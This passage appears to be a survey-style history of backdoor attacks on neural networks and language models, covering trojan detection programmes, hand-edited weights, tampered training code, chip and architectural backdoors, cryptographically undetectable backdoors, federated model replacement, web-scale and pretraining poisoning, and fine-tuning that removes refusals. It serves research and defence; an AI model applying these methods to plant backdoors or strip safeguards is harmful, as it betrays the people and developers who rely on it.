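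Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, explain that organisations often can't see a supplier's training data or training process. The programme therefore largely excluded the search for poisoned data. It also largely excluded backdoors built into a network's architecture, on the grounds that a buyer could find them by comparing the design with a published one. Gu and colleagues had ruled out changes to the architecture for much the same reason.

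Research teams submitted detectors as sealed software, and the US standards institute NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen. For each model, the detector had to return a probability that the model contained a trojan. During the programme, the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

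The teams also received labelled examples of clean and trojaned models for building their detectors. They got 1,000 in the first round, far more than any buyer would have. The programme deliberately cut the number over time, and a 2024 round on language models supplied only 12.

Two approaches did best. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, was fast. It worked best on small models when there were other models to compare them with, and became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion, the approach used in Neural Cleanse, took more computation but was arguably the most successful, especially on the larger models of later rounds.

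Detectors tended to overfit to a single round, and adapting them from images to text took a lot of work. Clean models caused false alarms because they sometimes learn shortcuts that behave much like backdoors. The teams could weaken a trojan but never be sure they had removed it. Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept.

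In the 2024 round, four teams' detectors separated clean from trojaned language models perfectly, which seems at odds with this last judgement. But the test set held only 12 models, and each trigger in the trojaned ones had to work more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and at worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers had made little difference. Detectors that do well on nearly perfect backdoors may therefore miss those that work only occasionally. For some backdoors, there are proofs that no efficient test can find them.

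### Scoring attacks and defences

Most papers in the field report both clean accuracy and attack success rate, which correspond to the dishonest trainer's two goals in BadNets. Benchmarks such as TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench made comparisons easier by running many attacks and defences under common conditions. BackdoorLLM did the same for language models, with attacks on data, weights, internal activity and step-by-step reasoning.

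TrojAI combined the two measures into one score for repairs, called fidelity:

fidelity = (*S*<sub>before</sub> − *S*<sub>after</sub>) / *S*<sub>before</sub> × *A*<sub>after</sub> / *A*<sub>before</sub>

where *S* is the attack success rate and *A* is the clean accuracy. For language models, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, replaces clean accuracy. By this formula, fine-pruning would score 0.97 on the ordinary speech attack and 0.73 on the ordinary traffic-sign attack.

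The programme settled on ROC-AUC to measure detectors. It is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. ROC-AUC doesn't tell a buyer how high a score should count as trojaned when she has only one model to check.

Attack success has a similar drawback. The experimenter can measure it because he planted the trigger, but the user can't.

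### What detectors for language models still assume

Recent detectors for language models mostly serve the person who downloads a finished model, but they differ in what they assume she has. *ToxScreen* (2026) assumes she has the weights but neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. It also assumes she knows what kind of behaviour she is worried about. That knowledge replaces the list of labels in Neural Cleanse, which tried each label in turn. A language model can produce too many different texts to try each one, so she has to say what to look for.

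*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) drops that requirement but assumes that the attacker fine-tuned an honest model and that the defender has the weights from before and after. The buyer in *Neural Trojans* had no clean original to compare with. The assumption is reasonable for a modified copy of a well-known open model, but it doesn't cover a model that was corrupted from the start.

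In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the defender needs no data, no collection of example models and no suspicion that a backdoor exists, and never runs the model. A calculation on the fine-tuned weights ranks every word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and a fragment of the trigger phrase ranks first. But an attacker who knew which layers the method uses could evade it completely, reducing recovery to 0 of 16 models.

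*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the defender the least access. She has downloaded a model from a public site such as Hugging Face, but can only type inputs and read the outputs. The stated reason is that downloaders typically can't inspect the training data or compare the weights with the originals. That is often true, but they do have the weights, so the restriction better fits a customer who uses a model through a company's website.

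## More power for the trainer: code, weights and architecture (2018–2026)

Gu and colleagues let the dishonest trainer do anything except change the architecture, but they made nearly all their backdoors with poisoned images. From 2018 on, other researchers studied what else a supplier could tamper with, including the chip, the training code and the architecture. In 2022, a group that included cryptographers returned to the hired-trainer scenario and proved that the trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find.

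### Extra neurons

In *PoTrojan*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2018) considered companies that buy a finished model as compiled code or built into a chip. These buyers can't see the architecture, so the supplier can add a few neurons without changing any of the existing weights.

Their simplest example is a network that converts four binary digits into a number from 0 to 15. An added neuron outputs 1 only if the four digits sum to 4, which happens only for 1111. Its connection to the output has a weight of −1, so the network outputs 13.9 for 1111 instead of 14.9. The network's other 15 outputs stay the same.

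In an image classifier, the added neuron fires only when the layer below produces the same total as it does for one picture chosen by the attacker. The neuron then adds to the next layer the values that make that layer respond as it would to a picture of the target class. Zou and colleagues tried this with five pictures in every layer of AlexNet and VGG16. Each picture always triggered its own neuron, and none of 1,000 other pictures triggered any of them. A new photograph of the same object would almost certainly not trigger the neuron either, and Zou and colleagues acknowledged that this limits the attack.

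Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, removed this limit with TrojanNet, a separate module of 32 neurons that examines one patch of 4 by 4 pixels. The triggers are patches with 5 black and 11 white pixels, which gives 4,368 patterns, enough for a different one for every label. The attacker trains the module to recognise these patterns and to output zeros for anything else. A final layer then combines the two sets of scores:

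combined = *α* · module + (1 − *α*) · original

With *α* = 0.7, the module gives its label a score of 0.7 when it recognises a trigger, and the original network can't give any label more than 0.3. Without a trigger, the module contributes nothing, so the original network determines the output.

TrojanNet worked every time for all 1,000 ImageNet labels and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Poisoning is less effective with multiple targets. When Tang and colleagues increased the number of target labels in a BadNets attack on traffic signs from one to eight, the attack's success rate fell from 97.4% to 52.3%. Neural Cleanse did not flag TrojanNet because the module outputs zeros for clean images, so there is almost no gradient to guide the search for a trigger.

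TrojanNet is a small version of the parallel network that Gu and colleagues had ruled out because the user would notice it. The module has 0.01% as many parameters as VGG16, but it forms a separate branch from the image to the output. Tang and colleagues assumed that the user would run detection software on the model but would not compare its layers with the design she ordered.

### Trojans in the chip

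A user with an honest trainer and clean weights is still at risk if someone has tampered with the chip that runs the network. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) placed the attacker in a chip factory or at a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks. They assumed the designer had wired the trained weights into the chip for speed, so the attacker would know the architecture and every weight but would not have the training or test data.

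He picks a trigger image and one layer of the network, then calculates which neurons in that layer he would have to disturb, and by how much, to make the later layers reach the wrong answer. This is the same kind of calculation that produces adversarial examples, applied to an inner layer instead of pixels. Finally, he adds circuits that detect the values the trigger image produces in that layer and create the disturbance.

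On MNIST digits, the attack needed to alter an average of only 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth hidden layer of a seven-layer network, and the test images did not reveal the change. Examining the weights would not help the buyer, because they are exactly the ones the designer intended. In *SIN2*, Liu, Wen and Jin (2018) planted trojans that use both the model and the software that runs it, as Geigel had done in 2013.

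### A change to the training code

Song and colleagues showed in 2017 that a supplier of training code could steal a user's data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) showed in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that such a supplier could also plant backdoors. Their attacker changes only the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training or the finished model.

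For each batch of images, the altered code first computes the ordinary loss. It then makes copies with the trigger, gives them the attacker's labels, and computes a second loss on those. The code returns

*L* = *α*<sub>0</sub>*L*<sub>main</sub> + *α*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>backdoor</sub>

and the rest of the program reduces this sum as usual. The poisoned images exist only briefly in memory, so the user's dataset stays clean.

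A hired trainer could try several values for the two constants and keep the best, but a blind attacker can't. His code therefore chooses them during training, by minimising

‖*α*<sub>0</sub>*g*<sub>main</sub> + *α*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>backdoor</sub>‖<sup>2</sup>

where the *g*s are the gradients of the two losses and the constants are positive or zero and add up to 1. Suppose the gradients are at right angles and the main one is four times as long. The solution is then *α*<sub>0</sub> = 1/17 and *α*<sub>1</sub> = 16/17, so the larger gradient can't drown out the smaller one.

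This refinement helped but was perhaps not essential. In a test with two backdoors, the network classified 96.0% of ordinary images correctly with it and 94.5% with fixed, equal constants. Both backdoors worked more than 93% of the time in either case.

A single-pixel trigger made an ImageNet classifier label 99% of images "hen", while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 69.1% to 68.9%. Another backdoor made a face-counting network identify four particular people with 62% accuracy.

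In a third experiment, a backdoored program that judges film reviews rated 98% of those mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive, compared with 53% for the clean version. Any reviewer who mentions the name sets off the backdoor, so, unlike in BadNets, the attacker doesn't need to present the trigger himself.

The attack makes training slower and uses more memory, but the user could notice this only if she knew what was normal for her data and hardware. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced the extra work by attacking only a tenth of the batches. They acknowledged that someone who inspected the code could find the backdoor, but the automated tests in three popular code libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. Gao and colleagues thought this kind of attack could reach the widest range of victims, because it tampers with code that many people share.

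### Weights set by hand

Hong and colleagues kept the BadNets scenario but had the trainer write the backdoor directly into the weights. The trainer needs only a small sample of suitable images to do this.

The trainer first switches off neurons one at a time to find those the network can do without. Among these, he selects the ones whose outputs differ most between images with and without the trigger, usually 3% to 10% of the neurons in a layer. He increases the weights leading into them until their outputs for the two kinds of image barely overlap. He then strengthens the path from these neurons to the label he wants. In the convolutional layers, he can also replace a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern.

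To protect the backdoor from fine-tuning, the attacker adjusts the biases so that the chosen neurons output almost nothing on clean images. He deliberately creates the kind of idle neurons that often protect ordinary backdoors.

In every network that Hong and colleagues altered, across four image datasets, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and clean accuracy fell by at most about 3 points. They argued that no complete defence is possible, because an attacker who knows a defence can adjust the weights to get around it. They compared this to software, where no automatic tool can find and remove every piece of malicious code, though the analogy does not prove their claim. They suggested that the trainer supply a cryptographic proof that the training was honest.

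### A backdoor that survives new weights

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor built into the architecture, which many users copy from published code even if they train all the weights themselves. An extra connection carries the original image through a trigger detector with no trainable weights, directly to a late layer.

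In the first version, the detector computes (*e*<sup>*v*</sup> − 1)<sup>10</sup> for each pixel, where the brightness *v* runs from −1 for black to 1 for white. A white pixel gives about 224, a mid-grey one 0 and a black one 0.01, so only white pixels contribute much. The improved version applies a similar formula to the image and to its negative, averages each result over squares of 3 by 3 pixels, and multiplies the two averages. The product is large only where white and black pixels lie close together, as in the small checkerboard used as the trigger. The network adds this product to the late layer's values. The product is close to zero for most ordinary images, but the trigger makes it large enough to disrupt the network's answer.

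The group first compared three attacks on a network that the user does not retrain. They made 50 attempts at each attack and kept the best, as a dishonest trainer could:

| Attack | Ordinary images correct | Images with trigger correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Weights edited by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Altered architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

The images fall into ten classes, so guessing would achieve 10%. BadNets did as well as the altered architecture here, but not when the user changed the weights. When the group took a network trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones, the BadNets backdoor faded slowly and the architectural one remained. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after a single pass through the data, although Hong and colleagues had designed theirs to withstand fine-tuning. The change of task may explain the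 difference.

The group then replaced all the weights with random ones and trained the networks on photographs of faces. The other two backdoors disappeared, while the architectural one still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The attacker can't choose which wrong answer the network gives, because he doesn't know what weights the user's training will produce.

A direct connection from the image to a late layer is also a clue for anyone who inspects the architecture. It stands out in a simple network, but less so in designs generated by automatic search, which can be very hard to read. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, found that no mainstream benchmark includes detailed labels for the malicious parts of an architecture, so it is hard to measure how well a defence removes them.

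### A secret key for the loan classifier

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) returned explicitly to the outsourced trainer in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on private validation data, as the BadNets user does. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

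Formally, the backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a classifier and produces the key. The second takes any input *x* and the key, and returns a similar input *x*′ for which the classifier gives the opposite answer.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In black-box undetectability, the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. In white-box undetectability, the tester also has the model's complete description, including every weight.

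The group's first construction uses digital signatures. A signer has a secret key for signing messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones. The trainer builds the backdoor as follows:

1. He trains an ordinary model *h* and generates a pair of keys.
2. He divides every input into three parts: a long part *w*, a single bit *y*, and a block *σ* of *n* bits, just long enough for a signature.
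3. He adds a circuit that contains the public key and checks whether *σ* is a valid signature for *w* and *y* together.
4. If it is, the model gives the answer that *y* specifies. Otherwise, it gives *h*'s answer.

As a formula, the model he delivers is

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)<sup>*y*</sup> if *σ* is valid for (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise

where the two possible answers are 1 and −1. To use the backdoor, he sets *y* to the answer he wants, signs *w* and *y* with his secret key, and writes the signature into *σ*. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits of the input.

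The bank could notice a difference between *h̃* and *h* only by forging a valid signature. Even if it collected applications that the company had altered, it could not use them to alter another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. A BadNets sticker lacks this property because anyone who sees the sticker can copy it.

The theorem covers any training procedure, as long as the inputs have room for a signature. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and the trainer could hide a signature in their last bits. A loan application with a few dozen numbers has much less room, so the bank example is harder to carry out than it sounds.

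The bank might still find the signature-checking circuit by examining the network, so this backdoor is undetectable only in the black-box sense. Adding the circuit also changes the network the user ordered, which the BadNets threat model does not allow.

Fine-tuning usually leaves the circuit unchanged. Its output is the same for every input without a valid signature, so the gradients of its weights are zero. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can protect any network from gradient-based training by making three copies and taking the majority vote of their outputs. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the majority output stays the same and every gradient is zero. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would see no change, which should make her suspicious.

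### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction is undetectable even to someone who examines every weight, but it covers a much narrower class of models. These have one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. He trains only the output weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. The model's answer is the sign of

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>*i*</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>))

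where the entries of each *g*<sub>*i*</sub> should come from a normal distribution and each *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is a random number between 0 and 1. This method is known as random Fourier features.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector *s* and draws the *g*<sub>*i*</sub> so that every product *g*<sub>*i*</sub> · *s* is extremely close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, if *g*<sub>*i*</sub> · *s* = 3.5, the angle increases by 7π, and cos(*θ* + 7π) = −cos *θ*. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too.

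Each *g*<sub>*i*</sub> looks like an ordinary random vector to anyone who doesn't know *s*. An efficient way to tell the difference would solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base newer encryption methods on them. Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a similar construction for networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

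| Construction | Models covered | Undetectable to a tester who sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Any, if the inputs are long enough | Only the answers | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosines with random, untrained weights | The whole model | Certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer of ReLU neurons with random, untrained weights | The whole model | It is hard to find a sparse pattern planted in random data |

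The cosine backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *s*, and then use it on any other input.

The white-box theorems also don't cover ordinary deep networks, in which training changes the random starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in those weights could survive training. A later theoretical paper, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), addresses deep networks.

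The trainer in the second construction uses the agreed data, architecture and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof of honest training that Hong and colleagues proposed would therefore expose him only if it also covered those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that the user could supply the random numbers herself, require a proof that the trainer drew them correctly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. These measures work only if she knows exactly what training she wants and is paying just for the computation. It is much harder to check a trainer she hired for his expertise.

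### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues also analysed a defence that doesn't require the user to detect the backdoor. Before each decision, the user adds random noise to several copies of the input, runs the model on all of them and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the original and altered inputs get nearly the same average, regardless of how the model works internally.

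The average stays accurate only if similar inputs have similar correct answers and the inputs are distributed smoothly enough. More noise protects against larger changes but reduces accuracy further. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can make larger changes or encode the signature so that it survives the noise. The defence is therefore most useful when the attacker has to keep changes small, for example because a person also looks at the input.

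### What poisoning alone can't do

A follow-up paper, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), helps show which powers the trainer needs for a backdoor of this kind. It considers a trainer who has a secret rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor, but can teach the rule to the model only through the labels of poisoned examples.

Suppose an attacker uses *m* poisoned examples to plant a backdoor rule. A defender who has *m* similar examples, each labelled by whether it sets off the backdoor, can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as his. Since his model also had to learn the rule from examples, he can't use poisoning to plant a working rule that she has no feasible way to reconstruct.

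Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When finding the key amounted to a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The result doesn't help the BadNets user much, because she has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko suggests defenders could get examples by deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, or by investigating an attack afterwards. The proof does not establish whether she could detect the backdoor in the first place, and it does not cover trainers who use other methods, such as the tampered random numbers of Goldwasser and colleagues. Kaneko also cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who wrote a cryptographic backdoor directly into a model's weights,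 and Christiano and colleagues (2025), who showed that some backdoors are impossible to defend against if the attacker can choose the model's function directly.

### Three assumptions from 2017

Fixing the architecture, as the user does in BadNets, now protects her only if she writes the model's code herself or compares it with a version she trusts. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the dataset, by writing it into the weights, the architecture or the chip, or by having the training code create poisoned examples as it runs. Better inspection probably cannot expose every backdoor, because doing so in models with random features would require an efficient solution to problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

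## New parties under suspicion: data suppliers, customers and developers (2018–2026)

BadNets treats only the trainer as a possible attacker. It assumes that the user's data are clean and that she does not want to sabotage her own model. Both assumptions became harder to keep once thousands of phones could train one model together, language models learned from text that strangers had put on the web, and companies sold fine-tuning to customers they knew little about.

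### One phone among thousands

Federated learning spreads training over many users' devices. For example, phones can jointly train a keyboard's next-word predictor without revealing what anyone types. In each round, a server sends the current joint model to a random group of participants. Each participant trains it on local data and sends back the change in the weights, and the server updates the joint model with the average of these changes.

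*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who controls one or a few of the participants, perhaps through malware on their phones. He controls the data and training on those devices and the weights they send back to the server, but has no influence over the averaging or the honest participants. He therefore has the powers of the BadNets trainer, but only over a small contribution to the model.

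Averaging would normally dilute that contribution. If *G* is the joint model, *n* the number of participants and *L*<sub>*i*</sub> the model that participant *i* has trained, the server computes

new *G* = *G* + (*η*/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*L*<sub>*i*</sub> − *G*)

where the sum covers the participants chosen for that round and *η* sets how far each round moves the model. Suppose the attacker has trained a corrupted model *X* and wants it to become the joint model. Late in training, the honest changes are small and roughly cancel out, so he can submit

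*L* = *G* + (*n*/*η*)(*X* − *G*)

and the averaging turns this into *X*. If the server picks ten participants per round and takes the plain average of their models, *n*/*η* is 10, so he makes his change ten times as large.

With this method, which the group called model replacement, one attacker brought the joint model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task in a single round. Later rounds of honest training tend to erase the backdoor, but an attacker controlling fewer than 1% of the participants could preserve it. In a word-prediction test with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy, while attackers who could only poison their own data needed 400. The difference roughly measures how much an attacker gains by controlling the training as well as the data.

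The trigger could also be a feature that already occurs in the world, such as a racing stripe that makes the model classify a car as a bird, so the attacker never has to modify an input.

Auror, the 2016 defence for collaborative learning, compared the gradients users sent in. Federated systems with secure aggregation hide individual contributions from the server to protect privacy, so the server can't compare them, spot an abnormally large change or trace it to a phone. Even if the server could inspect each contribution, an attacker could train his model to resemble the honest ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues evaded fairly sophisticated detectors this way.

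*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practical systems, and considers it more plausible that attackers submit corrupted updates over many rounds. It adds that the backdoor may fade if only one participant attacks. The 2018 group had counted an attack as successful if the backdoor worked well for even one round, reasoning that a security hole is dangerous even if someone closes it later.

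### Six ways in

By 2020, outsourcing was one entry in a longer list. Gao and colleagues sorted backdoor attacks into six routes:

| Route | Attacker | What the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | Supplier of software used in training | The code, but neither the data nor the model |
| Outsourcing | Hired trainer | The data, the training and the weights |
| Pretrained models | Publisher of a model that others reuse | The published model, but not the user's later training |
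| Data collection | Source of some of the examples | Those examples |
| Collaborative learning | One of the participants | His own data and updates |
| After deployment | Intruder on the computer that runs the model | The weights in its memory |

They considered outsourcing the easiest route, because the attacker has all the data, chooses the trigger and runs the training, and can even train the model to evade known defences. Attacks after deployment are much harder, since the intruder first has to get into the machine. One such attack planted a backdoor in a small image classifier by changing just 84 bits out of 88 million, but the researchers only worked out which bits to change and didn't carry out the attack on a computer's memory.

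The review's classification is not always convincing. It lists the Berkeley glasses attack under outsourcing, although the victim trains her own network and the attacker never has access to it.

Many organisations are vulnerable during data collection because they rely on outside examples. Antivirus companies train on files that their users submit, since an expert can take ten hours to characterise a single malicious program and a company can't easily produce all its examples itself. The review describes how Severi and colleagues planted a backdoor in malware classifiers by poisoning as little as 2% of the malware. Another example of outside data in the review is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with.

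### Accepting a model that does everything

The user in BadNets can judge a network by a single accuracy score because every digit has one correct label and her validation set resembles the images she will later classify.

Neither condition holds for a general language model, which answers questions, writes programs and operates computers. Most requests have no single correct answer, and people keep finding uses that the developer never considered, so no private set of examples can represent every use. Developers run dozens of benchmarks and separate tests for dangerous behaviour. A model may do better than its predecessor on some and worse on others, and someone has to decide which matter.

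Developers of large language models train their models themselves, so they have no hired trainer to distrust. They do have to worry about the training text, because they can read only a tiny part of it. The people who use the finished model often never see its weights.

### Buying a piece of a dataset

Hundreds of papers had assumed an attacker who could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get malicious examples into the data.

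They found an answer in how people shared large image collections. Many collections were only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the addresses were on domains that had expired, so anyone could buy those domains and replace the pictures, though not the captions. For $60, the group could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten collections they studied.

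Wikipedia was vulnerable in a different way, because the official copies used for training were made on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before a copy was taken would stay in that copy even after a volunteer had corrected the live page.

The group knew of no real attack of this kind. They told the maintainers, and six of the ten collections adopted integrity checks, which let a downloader confirm that an image is the one the maintainer originally listed, but not that the original image was harmless.

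### Two hundred and fifty documents

Studies of language models had usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the attacker would need to supply more of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, a lot for an outsider to plant.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to attack models of different sizes. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for making good use of a given amount of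 computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, which made eight set-ups. For each set-up, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training text and trained three models with each number, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model was supposed to produce after a trigger phrase. The group chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. A backdoor that makes a chatbot obey harmful requests would be measurable only after further training had taught the model to respond to requests and refuse some of them.

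To measure gibberish, they used perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> log *p*<sub>*j*</sub>)

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p*<sub>*j*</sub> is the probability that a language model gives to token *j* after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The group compared the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and regarded a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

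With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about equally well in both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest.

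The group also tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, in Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the share. When training continued on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at rates the group could not explain.

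The researchers concluded that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set offers more places to plant text while the attacker needs no more documents. Their experiments don't show how the attacker would get 250 documents past a developer's filters. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they noted that more complicated behaviour might take more examples.

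### From web page to finished agent

Two papers from 2026 took up these open points. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the text that outsiders post in comment sections ends up in training data. They planted comments in stored copies of web pages, not on the live web. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates mean that a planted comment would reach the training data from about 0.13% of pages. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final training set.

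That is feasible with automated posting, but the two results are hard to combine. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish attack, while about two thirds of planted false claims survived in substance. The figure of 250 documents is for the gibberish attack, so it applies to one of the behaviours that rewriting removes most easily.

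Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through the later stages of training. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. Its trigger was either a rare string of characters or an ordinary file path containing a company's name.

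| Model size | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent misbehaves at least once in 32 attempts. A 92.7% rate could therefore reflect as little as an 8% chance of misbehavior per attempt. The measure is reasonable for an agent that might encounter the trigger many times a day, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

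Ordinary tests again failed to reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Running more benchmarks does not help if none of them contains the trigger, which was also missing from the BadNets validation set.

This attack took far more than 250 documents. A 0.1% share was roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. Results vary a lot between runs. At 0.1%, one run reached 20.0%, although the average of three was 10.5%. The near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues found for gibberish evidently can't be used as an estimate for every behaviour.

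The two 2026 papers also report opposite effects of model size. In the agent experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor and then trained their models to follow instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Their attack had no trigger, which may explain the difference. Clean training can weaken a preference that is always active, but it may never activate a backdoor that requires a particular string.

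Hu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's commands before they run. The defender doesn't need to find the trigger, because a harmful command looks the same whatever caused it.

### When the customer is the suspect

In a commercial fine-tuning service, a company trains its language model further on data that a customer uploads. The company computes the weights, as in BadNets, but the usual worry is that the customer will use the data to remove the model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

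A provider can respond by testing the finished model with harmful requests before releasing it to the customer, but a backdoored model can pass that test. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened the attack. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

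The provider thus runs the acceptance test that the user ran in BadNets, and the customer tries to pass it. The provider is much better equipped than that user was, because it holds the poisoned data, has the weights from before and after training, and has the resources to retrain the model. It could use defences such as Spectral Signatures, which were useless to someone who had outsourced training.

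Reading the training data may not reveal that it is poisoned. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the training examples were requests to continue a list of numbers. One model wrote the answers for a user named Michael, and the original model wrote those for everyone else. A model trained on the mixture replied to Michael in German. When it was trained only on the Michael examples, at most 4.0% of its replies were in German, even with twenty times as many Michael examples. So the poison worked only when mixed with clean examples, which a provider might expect to dilute it.

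*AI Integrity*, a policy report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026), describes a similar problem with an attack called Phantom Transfer. A language model assigned to filter out the poisoned examples failed even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced. Users who never pay for fine-tuning may also be able to influence a model. If a developer trains the model on users' ratings of its answers, a coordinated group could give high ratings to the answers the group wants.

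### Suspects inside the company

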